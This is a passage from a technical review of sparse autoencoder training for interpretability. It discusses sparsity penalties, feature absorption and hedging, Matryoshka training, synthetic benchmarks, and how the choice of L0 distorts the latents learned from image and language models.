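Without the mask, the off-support penalty would also push down latents that top-k never selects. Those latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error to counter the penalty, so they die. For the image model CLIP on the Open Images dataset with $k = 32$, removing the mask raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues tested both penalties on three image models and two datasets, with $k$ set to 32, 64 and 128. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. They also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. The table gives the means for ImageNet at $k = 32$.

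| Image model | Measure | Top-k alone | With off-support penalty | With ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Monosemanticity | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| | Class purity | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |
| CLIP | Monosemanticity | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| | Class purity | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| SigLIP2 | Monosemanticity | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| | Class purity | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |

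The off-support penalty raised monosemanticity in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k. The ratio penalty raised it in all but two, both for SigLIP2 on ImageNet, where the score stayed at 0.586 for $k = 32$ and fell from 0.576 to 0.575 for $k = 64$. These differences are smaller than or about equal to the variation between training runs, so the ratio penalty had essentially no effect in these two cases.

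The off-support penalty barely changed reconstruction, raising $R^2$ from 0.776 to 0.780 for ViT-L/16 in the table. The two autoencoders would look almost the same on a sparsity-reconstruction curve, yet their class purity differs by more than half. This is good evidence that a training rule can affect how specialised the latents are without affecting the curve.

The size of the improvement is less certain because Jacquier and colleagues chose each $\lambda$ to maximise monosemanticity on validation data, subject to reconstruction being no worse. The monosemanticity score also measures similarity using the same image model whose activations the autoencoder decomposes, so latents could score highly for following that model's geometry instead of concepts that people recognise. Class purity is the better check because it uses human labels, which were not used to choose $\lambda$. But it favours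 latents that match ImageNet's classes, so a good latent for a colour or texture would score low.

The study covers only image models, and each input to the autoencoder is an embedding of a whole image. Autoencoders for language models instead process activations one token at a time. The gains also vary so much among three image models that I would not predict how large they would be for text.

A control experiment shows that the effect of an L1 penalty depends on which latents it penalizes. On Open Images with $k = 64$, Jacquier and colleagues applied L1 to all the latents in the mask, including the selected ones. As $\lambda$ grew, reconstruction deteriorated much faster than with the off-support penalty, and monosemanticity peaked at a lower value. L1 thus seems to help by suppressing weak responses, but to be harmful when it shrinks the latents that the reconstruction depends on.

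Both penalties also stopped the error from rising when the researchers used more latents than in training. This supports the interference explanation of overfitting to k, since the off-support penalty reduces the activations that a larger k would add. With fewer latents than in training, only the ratio penalty helped, because it concentrates the reconstruction in the strongest latents.

The off-support penalty may affect when a latent is active more than it affects what the latent represents. Jacquier and colleagues trained two autoencoders from the same random initialization, one with the penalty and one without, and compared latents at the same position. In their example, both latents represent the same concept, but the penalty raised the monosemanticity score from 0.528 to 0.865 by making the activating images more alike. They do not report how far the decoder columns moved, so it is unclear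 how much of the gain comes from a more selective encoder and how much from a different dictionary.

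## Synthetic data with nested and correlated features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations. They choose a set of feature directions. For each input, they randomly choose which features are present and how strongly, then add up those features' directions, scaled by strength. They train the autoencoder on only these sums, knowing which features and strengths produced each one.

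They can then compute the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder column and each feature direction, which shows what the latent writes. They can also use precision and recall to measure how well the latent detects a feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. The F1 score is their harmonic mean.

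In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) treat synthetic data with nested and correlated features as a minimum test. The activations are sparse sums of feature directions by construction, so a design that fails to find the features here is unlikely to find them in a language model. A design that passes may still fail on a language model, because its activations may not have this structure.

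The simplest synthetic features occur independently, but concepts in text often do not. Every golden retriever is a dog, and doctors and hospitals tend to appear together. Nested features can cause absorption, and both nested and correlated features can cause hedging.

### How a general latent develops gaps

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$ of length 1. The child occurs only when the parent does, and each has strength 1 when present. An autoencoder with two latents can represent them in two ways.

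| | Separate latents | Merged latent for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child | parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | merged latent at 1.41, parent latent off |
| L1 norm with both present | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0 with both present | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The merged latent's decoder column points along $p + c$. Merging has no drawback here, because the child never occurs alone and the dictionary still has a parent latent for inputs that contain only the parent.

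For this to work, the parent latent has to be off whenever the child is present. This happens if its encoder row changes from $p$ to $p - c$. The pre-activation is then 1 for the parent alone and $1 - 1 = 0$ for both together. The latent's decoder column is still $p$, so a researcher who inspected only the decoder would find nothing wrong. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the L1 penalty without affecting reconstruction.

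Their proof also covers partial merging. Let the parent's encoder row be $p - \delta c$ and the child's decoder column point along $c + \delta p$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If the decoder columns have length 1, the L1 norm with both features present is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at 0.5 and 1.41 at 1. (The original proof lets the child's column grow longer, so its L1 norm falls to 1.) An L1 penalty of any size therefore rewards each small step towards absorption.

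Like other merging, absorption reduces reconstruction error under top-k only when the separate features need more latents than $k$ allows. If $k = 1$ and only the parent and child features are present, separate latents leave one feature out, for an error of 1, while a merged latent reconstructs both. Gradient descent can reach the merged solution gradually. If top-k keeps the child latent and drops the parent latent, the residual is $p$, so the gradient update moves the child's decoder column towards $p$.

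### Absorption in small experiments

Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did, still on 5% of inputs. The autoencoder now learned the merged solution for those two features, while its latents for the other two remained correct.

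Absorption is less complete when the parent's strength varies. The merged latent writes parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent has to make up any difference. In one run, with the child at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 for a parent strength of 1.00, 0.12 for 0.90, and zero for 0.75. A weak form of absorption also appeared when the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences. The parent latent then activated at 1.00 when the parent appeared alone, but only at 0.67 when the child was also present.

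A BatchTopK autoencoder also absorbed the parent, although it had no L1 penalty. This experiment used 12 features, with an average of 2.14 present per input, and $k = 2$. Representing each feature with its own latent would have required slightly more active latents per input than $k$ allowed. Turning off the parent latent whenever the child is present lowers the average to 1.90, below the limit. The experiment shows that top-k can cause absorption when $k$ is slightly too small, but not that it does so when $k$ is large enough.

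### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption in language models using a concept with known answers, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to find a direction in the activations. They then looked for the latents in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders that best matched each probe. None of the autoencoders classified first letters as well as the probes.

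One autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, but it does not activate on the token "short". A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" activates instead. This second latent's decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

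The researchers also checked whether Gemma uses this contribution. They prompted it for the first letter of "short" and set individual latents to zero. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced Gemma's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the probe direction from that latent's decoder column, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The information about the letter S had therefore moved into the latent for the word.

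The absorption rate is the fraction of tokens with a given first letter, among those the probe classifies correctly, that are cases of absorption. A token counts as a case if none of the main latents for the letter activate on it, and a single other latent points partly along the probe direction and has by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. Both patterns fit the worked example, since a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents and greater sparsity favors merging. The measure undercounts because it misses cases where the main latent is only weakened or several latents share the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point Gemma has copied the first-letter information to a later token.

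Absorption appeared in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and top-k autoencoders for Llama. They trained only a few of these, to see whether absorption occurs at all, so the results do not show whether L1 or top-k causes more of it. Spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, because the token "short" always starts with S. Looser relationships between concepts may cause weaker absorption.

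### When the children collapse into the parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a different failure, which it also calls absorption. The children lose their separate latents and the parent latent represents them all, whereas in the other kind of absorption the parent latent stops firing. The paper calculates when an L0 penalty favors this solution.

In their model, each child direction is the parent direction $v$ plus a part of its own, $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so a small $\alpha$ means that the children closely resemble the parent. If $m$ children are active, the input is $m v + \alpha \sum r_i$. Using $m$ child latents gives zero error and a penalty of $\lambda m$. Using only a parent latent gives an error of $\alpha^2 m$ and a penalty of $\lambda$. The parent is the cheaper choice when

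$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 m}{m - 1} .$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and three active children, the threshold is 0.375. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the loss is 1.8 with the three child latents and 1.35 with the parent latent. The formula has no threshold for one active child ($m = 1$), because replacing one latent with another doesn't reduce the penalty. It therefore doesn't apply to cases like "short", where each token is only one word.

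An L1 penalty encourages this collapse much less. To replace three child latents that would each be active at 1.12, the parent latent has to be active at 3. The replacement lowers L0 from 3 to 1 but the L1 norm only from 3.35 to 3, and at $\lambda = 0.6$ the three separate latents remain the better solution. In this model, an L0-based rule loses the distinctions between similar concepts sooner than an L1 penalty does.

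Zhang and colleagues compared the losses of the two solutions on synthetic data for 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. The point where the parent solution began to have the lower loss was always within 15% of the formula's prediction. This mainly confirms the algebra, because no autoencoder was involved. Top-k autoencoders trained on 16 of the combinations switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 cases. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, they kept a parent latent along with latents for the children's distinctive parts.

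The evidence from real activations is harder to interpret. The researchers used groups of related nouns, such as fruits, and top-k autoencoders for Pythia-160M to measure whether the decoder columns matched the parent concept better than its children. The match should favour the parent more in families with a lower predicted threshold. In families not used to design the test, the correlations were in the predicted direction, at −0.605 for layer 6 and −0.914 for layer 11. Random groupings of nouns did not produce these correlations.

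But their preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, when the prediction required −0.6 or lower. They developed the new test after tracing this failure to an effect of family size. The new correlations control for family size, which leaves the similarity of the children as the main source of differences in the predicted threshold. Any theory in which similar concepts share a direction would predict much the same result. The study also has no L1 autoencoders for comparison, so it doesn't test whether L1 protects the children.

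### Splitting and composition

Specific latents are not always a sign of failure, because a wider autoencoder can divide a general concept among several latents that together still cover it. This is called feature splitting. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They detected such splits by checking whether a probe that uses two latents had an F1 score more than 0.03 higher than a probe that uses one.

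They do not consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, because a researcher can easily find both latents and may prefer the finer distinction. With absorption, however, the "starts with S" latent looks complete but fails to activate on some S words, which cannot be predicted from its other activations.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of splitting. If separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a latent for punctuation, the dictionary no longer contains the general concept, even though the language model may use it. The punctuation direction remains only as a component shared by the decoder columns of the narrower latents. The two views are compatible, because splitting helps someone who wants the finer categories but can hide a step in the model's computation from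 someone tracing it.

Composition, in which latents represent combinations of features instead of individual ones, is harder to defend. Suppose a dataset contains every combination of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent all the inputs with two active at a time, one for the colour and one for the shape. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle", need only one active at a time. The nine-latent dictionary has a lower L1 norm and a lower L0, but no latent for red or for triangles. As with absorption, the distortion becomes more likely as the dictionary grows, because more latents are available to represent combinations.

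This also limits what one can conclude from more specific latents in a wider autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who found that when they doubled the size of a dictionary, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

### One latent for two features

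An autoencoder that is too narrow has a different problem, called hedging. If it has no latent for some feature, it can lower its error by mixing part of that feature into the latent for a correlated one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this in an L1 autoencoder with one latent and two features to represent.

The features, here called A and B, had perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. A was present on 25% of inputs. B was present on 20% of inputs in the independent case, and the researchers created the other three cases by changing how often B appeared with and without A.

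| Relationship | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A only | None needed |
| B nested in A | 20% | 0% | A plus some of B | Still hedges |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A plus some of B | Removes the hedging |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | A minus some of B | Still hedges |

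To see why, suppose the latent has an activation of 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. On inputs without A, only the decoder's offset contributes to the reconstruction, so the best offset contains the average amount of B on those inputs. The decoder column must then add the change in that average when A is present, which is the difference between the two frequencies in the table (0, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1). In the independent case, the offset did learn B with strength 0.2.

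In the nested case, the latent's component along B was about a quarter of its component along A, slightly more than the 0.2 from this calculation. The encoder row had also gained a component along B, which made the latent more active when B was present. If the encoder and decoder tilt toward B by the same amount, the best ratio is 0.24.

Squared error rewards this mixing because it penalises one large miss more heavily than several small ones. Suppose A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with B on 10%. A latent that represents only A has an error of 1 on the joint inputs, for an average of 0.10 over all inputs. Tilting it 17 degrees towards B creates an error of 0.08 when A is alone but lowers the error on joint inputs to 0.45, so the average falls to 0.07. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for this example and found its minimum between the two features, both without an L1 penalty and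 with an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

When A and B are positively correlated, the result depends on the penalty coefficient. The latent hedged at $\lambda = 0.001$ but represented only A at $\lambda = 0.1$. Mixing B into the encoder row makes the latent active on inputs that contain B alone, which adds to the penalty. When B is nested in A, no inputs contain B alone, so this extra penalty does not arise. When the features are anti-correlated, the negative component of B lowers the latent's activation, so the penalty does not discourage hedging.

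In both correlated cases, an autoencoder with two latents recovered A and B perfectly, even with the weak penalty, so the hedging in these experiments came from having too few latents. Activating too few latents at once can also cause hedging, even when the dictionary is large enough.

### Measuring hedging in Gemma 2

One can look for hedging in a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model by adding latents and seeing how the existing ones change. If an existing latent's decoder column contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the column. Chanin and colleagues used this effect to define a measure called the hedging degree.

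They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens and then made two versions of it. One received $N = 64$ new latents and the other stayed as it was. Both trained on the same further 250 million tokens, so that the new latents were the only planned difference between them. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two versions in the decoder column of old latent $i$, and let $n$ be the number of old latents. The hedging degree is

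$$h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert P_{\text{new}}\, \Delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\, \Delta_i \rVert \Big).$$

$P_{\text{new}}$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the new decoder columns, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random ones. Subtracting the random projection removes the overlap that would arise from noise. The measure uses decoder columns because absorption should change the parent's encoder row but not its decoder column.

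In a separate test, they added a single latent to an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for style sheets and other linked files. The synthetic experiments predict hedging for nested pairs like this one.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer. It decreased with width but did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. L0 had a smaller effect. BatchTopK autoencoders showed somewhat more hedging when L0 was very low.

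BatchTopK autoencoders also hedged more than L1 ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty may reduce hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in the experiment with one latent. BatchTopK doesn't penalize activation size, so there is no direct penalty when a latent also responds to B alone, though that activation may still displace another latent's from the top k.

The explanation is plausible, but the BatchTopK autoencoders used a learning rate about four times as high as the L1 ones. A higher rate lets old decoder columns move further after the new latents are added, which could raise the hedging degree even if both kinds of autoencoder had hedged equally to begin with. The BatchTopK autoencoders also had an auxiliary loss to keep the new latents alive. A fair comparison would need to match these settings.

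Absorption and hedging respond to width in opposite ways, so changing the width cannot cure both.

| | Absorption | Hedging from insufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure to use fewer or weaker latents | pressure to reduce squared error |
| Relationship between features | nested, or nearly so | nested or correlated |
| Latents available | one for each feature | too few |
| Effect on the general latent | encoder changes, decoder stays correct | encoder and decoder both change |
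| Effect of a wider dictionary | usually worse | better |
| Effect of an L1 penalty | directly rewards it | can reduce it for positive correlations |
| Effect of top-k | rewards it when places are scarce | no direct penalty against it |

### Matryoshka training

The nested reconstructions of a Matryoshka autoencoder counter absorption. Each one uses an initial segment of the ordered dictionary. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is the sum

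$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes, plus any sparsity penalty and auxiliary loss. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used segments of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The early latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they do best by learning general features. Later latents can specialise.

The parent and child from the first example show why this works. Suppose the smallest segment contains only the parent latent. When both features are present, the segment's error is 1 if the latent is active at 1, and 2 if the latent is inactive, because the segment then reconstructs nothing. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every such input but reduces the L1 penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

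Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka autoencoders on a synthetic tree of 20 features. A standard L1 autoencoder had parent latents that did not activate when a child feature was present, whereas the Matryoshka version recovered the features almost perfectly. Both used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, so the nested loss can prevent absorption without a change of sparsity rule. On Gemma 2 2B, where they used BatchTopK, the nested loss lowered the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at an L0 of 40, although the variance explained fell from 72% to 70%.

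For a small model trained on children's stories, for example, an autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had a specific latent for Lily, but its general latent for female words still activated on the name.

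But the smallest segment is itself a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. In the example, its single latent can lower the segment's error by tilting towards the child, just as a latent for A tilts towards B. Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder row, while hedging adds a positive one. They therefore multiplied each segment's loss by a coefficient $\beta$ to make the two components cancel.

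One experiment used a parent feature with three children, each present on 15% of the parent's occurrences. The parent latent showed absorption with $\beta = 0$ for the inner segment and hedging with a very large $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$ it was almost correct. The experiment started from the correct solution to see whether training would move away from it, so it does not show that an autoencoder would find that solution from a random start.

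Balancing is also harder when the children differ in frequency. When the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, the best coefficient was about 0.17, but the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and was slightly too weak on the rarest. In BatchTopK Matryoshka autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, setting each inner segment's coefficient to 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several, but not all, measures of latent quality.

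### Thousands of features at once

Toy experiments with a few features can isolate a cause, but they do not show how it interacts with other effects in a large dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where an average of 34 features are present per input. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child can occur only with its parent, and features are also correlated across the dataset. They train autoencoders with 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders probably also have fewer latents than the network has features. With this setup, hedging and absorption can occur in the same dictionary.

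They tested L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders. They adjusted the L1 penalty coefficient automatically during training to compare L1 with the others at equal L0. Matryoshka had the best F1 scores and its decoder columns matched the true features most closely, despite its poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal, and no design recovered the features perfectly.

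Matching Pursuit had the opposite problem. It selects latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next, which removes some interference that a one-pass encoder cannot. It improved the reconstruction, but partly by using overlaps between feature directions to fit the input with the wrong latents. A better encoder can therefore lower reconstruction error without improving the dictionary.

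*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports much worse results on more crowded data. Its inputs have 100 dimensions and combine an average of 20 of 3,200 features with random directions. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Ordinary top-k recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

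The two benchmarks may disagree about Matryoshka because they have different amounts of interference. If 20 features of strength 1 are present, with random directions in 100 dimensions, the false projection onto an absent feature has a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 absent features would then have a projection above 1, twice the number of features present. With 34 such features in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and almost no absent feature would have a projection above 1.

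Nobody knows which of these conditions is closer to a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in their data overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The most striking result for the choice of sparsity rule is that, of top-k and BatchTopK, one found nearly all the features in a setting where the other found almost none. The two differ only in that top-k fixes the number of active latents for each input, while BatchTopK fixes the average.

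## Experiments that vary the number of active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) changed only L0, keeping the autoencoder's design the same, and found that the dictionary changed with it. They dispute the assumption, made by researchers who compare methods on the sparsity-reconstruction curve, that the dictionary can be correct whether L0 is low or high. These researchers treat L0 as a free choice between a simpler description at lower L0 and a more accurate reconstruction at higher L0.

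### Five features and slightly too few active latents

The smallest experiment has five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so inputs contain two features on average, which is the true L0 of the data. One feature, which I'll call the shared feature, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. The autoencoders use BatchTopK, so the target L0 can be a fraction.

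With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, each latent for the other four features picked up a positive component of the shared feature, but no component of the remaining three. This run started from the correct dictionary and training moved away from it, so an unlucky initialization cannot explain the result.

When the researchers made the correlation negative, the latents learned a negative component of the shared feature instead. This case may matter more in practice, because most concepts in text rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

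The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero. It also grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, a shortfall of about 15%, the latents resembled the features so little that the researchers could no longer measure the mixing systematically, even though the dictionary had the right number of latents.

### Fifty features

The larger experiment has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations. The most common feature is present in about a third of inputs and the rarest in 5%. The true L0 is 11, and the autoencoders have 50 latents, one for each feature.

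| L0 in training | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes correlated features, and those for common features are worst |
| 11 | All 50 features, exactly |
| 18 | Many correct latents, along with others that mix features |

In these experiments, a low L0 caused more widespread damage than a high L0, although its effects are less familiar. Most researchers already expect a high L0 to cause trouble, because an autoencoder with many active latents is under little pressure to find sparse directions.

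A low squared error does not show that an autoencoder has learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while an autoencoder that the researchers built from the true feature directions and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The autoencoder with the true directions has to omit about six of the eleven features present in an average input. Feature strengths average 1, and BatchTopK drops the weakest activations, so each omission adds roughly 0.8 to the error. The trained autoencoder does better because each active latent also reconstructs parts of features that often occur with its own.

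On a sparsity-reconstruction curve, the correct dictionary therefore looks worse than the incorrect one at every L0 below 11. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post about the same experiment, reports that at an L0 of 1 the trained latents had virtually no relation to the true features but achieved much better reconstruction than the correct dictionary.

This makes the reconstruction results for language models harder to interpret. The comparison that ranked BatchTopK first and L1 last among seven methods used an L0 below 100, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If the right L0 for that layer is higher, a method could lead partly because it mixes features more effectively.

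### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about why squared error rewards mixing. Theorem F.1 covers two features with perpendicular directions and an autoencoder with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The autoencoder has no biases, and its encoder rows equal its decoder columns. If the two features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes them.

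In the paper's example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur together on another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. Both features have strength 1. The correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent about 34 degrees towards the second feature lowers the average error to 0.154.

The example keeps the second latent fixed at the second feature, which never occurs alone. If the second latent can also move, the error falls to zero when it points along the sum of the two directions and the first latent stays correct. This is the absorption solution from the parent-and-child example, so the same shortage of active latents can cause either kind of failure.

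Theorem F.2 allows any number of perpendicular features, with one latent for each. It again assumes that encoder rows equal decoder columns and that there are no biases, and it uses ordinary top-k. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

To see why, suppose latent $i$ is active on an input while feature $j$ is present but its latent misses the top k. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If we tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the expected error changes at the rate

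$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] .$$

On all other inputs, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total.

The theorem requires only that the features sometimes occur together, not that they are correlated. On its own, it predicts that both uncorrelated and anti-correlated features will mix with a positive sign. This does not quite fit the experiments, where uncorrelated features did not mix and anti-correlated features mixed with a negative sign.

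I think the offset in the trained autoencoders explains the difference. It can add the average omitted amount of each feature to every reconstruction, so a latent only has to correct for how far the omitted amount is above or below that average when the latent is active. Under BatchTopK, this gap is about zero for independent features, positive for positively correlated ones and negative for anti-correlated ones.

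Ordinary top-k may behave differently. Each active latent takes up one of the k places, so other features on the same input are more likely to be left out. Even independent features could then mix. The experiments do not test this, because they include only BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

### Changing L0 during training

An autoencoder with the right final L0 can still learn incorrect latents if its L0 started too low. Using the fifty-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and kept it there for the last 5,000. The autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

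Their explanation is that a low L0 drives the latents into a local minimum. When few latents can be active, mixed latents reconstruct better than the correct ones, and gradient descent then struggles to undo the mixture. A high L0 creates no comparable pressure towards a particular wrong dictionary. The SAE that started with a low L0 might have recovered with more than 5,000 steps at the right value, though the one that started high needed no more than that.

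Some L1 recipes already start training with more active latents than they end with. For the L1 autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the penalty coefficient gradually over the first third of training, so the pressure towards sparsity was weak at first. A top-k autoencoder trains at its final k from the first step unless researchers add a schedule. This difference could affect a comparison of L1 and top-k if the final k is too low for early training.

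### Detecting an L0 that is too low

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers looked for a sign of mixing that needs no list of features. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder columns become more similar. For $n$ latents with decoder columns $v_i$, the decoder cosine measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(v_i, v_j) \rvert .$$

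Suppose two latents represent perpendicular features, and each also contains a component of 0.3 along a third feature. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. If one component is positive and the other negative, the cosine is −0.09, and taking the absolute value gives 0.09 again.

On the fifty-feature data, the measure averaged over five training runs was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed at roughly the same point when the researchers reduced the space to 40 dimensions, which forced the feature directions to overlap.

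The best L0 also depends on width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the measure was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active on an input. The latents were also most accurate near that L0, although they still hedged because the dictionary was too narrow. The results in *SynthSAEBench* fit this pattern. Its autoencoders are also too narrow for the data, and an L0 of 25 seemed to suit most designs, although the true L0 is 34.

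An average over all pairs of latents can reveal only widespread mixing. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so even several hundred cases of absorption, each involving one parent-child pair, would barely change the average.

### Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained three autoencoders at every L0, each on 500 million tokens. They also ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents predict a labelled concept.

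On Llama, the decoder cosine measure had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it was high at low L0 but nearly flat over a long range above that, with the minimum somewhere in the flat part. In both models, the measure began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing performance also peaked at about that L0.

The agreement is encouraging because the decoder measure uses no labels. But probing should improve as L0 rises even if the decoder directions stay the same, because an autoencoder with a low L0 discards more of the activation. This loss of information is harder to square with the decline above 200, since the reconstruction keeps getting more accurate. The probing results are therefore better evidence that L0 can be too high than that a low L0 mixes features.

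The researchers estimated that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is around 200 to 250. They found that most public autoencoders on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, have an L0 below 100. The estimate applies to one layer and one width, so it can't be the right target for every autoencoder on the site, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of them use too few active latents.

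This would also affect steering, in which researchers add a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If the latent mixes several features, steering with it adds all of them, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. A negative component is worse, because the reverse of a feature direction may not correspond to any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with sparse autoencoders, but did not test it.

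They acknowledge that some of the measure's minima are too broad to identify a single best L0, and that it matches sparse probing less closely when L0 is high. They recommend it mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where those exist. The measure may be most useful for biology and chemistry models, where researchers often have no labelled concepts to probe for.

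### A fixed count or a penalty

A wrong choice of k distorts the dictionary in top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders, whereas a penalty lets the number of active latents adjust to the data. On the fifty-feature data, JumpReLU autoencoders ended up near the true L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients.

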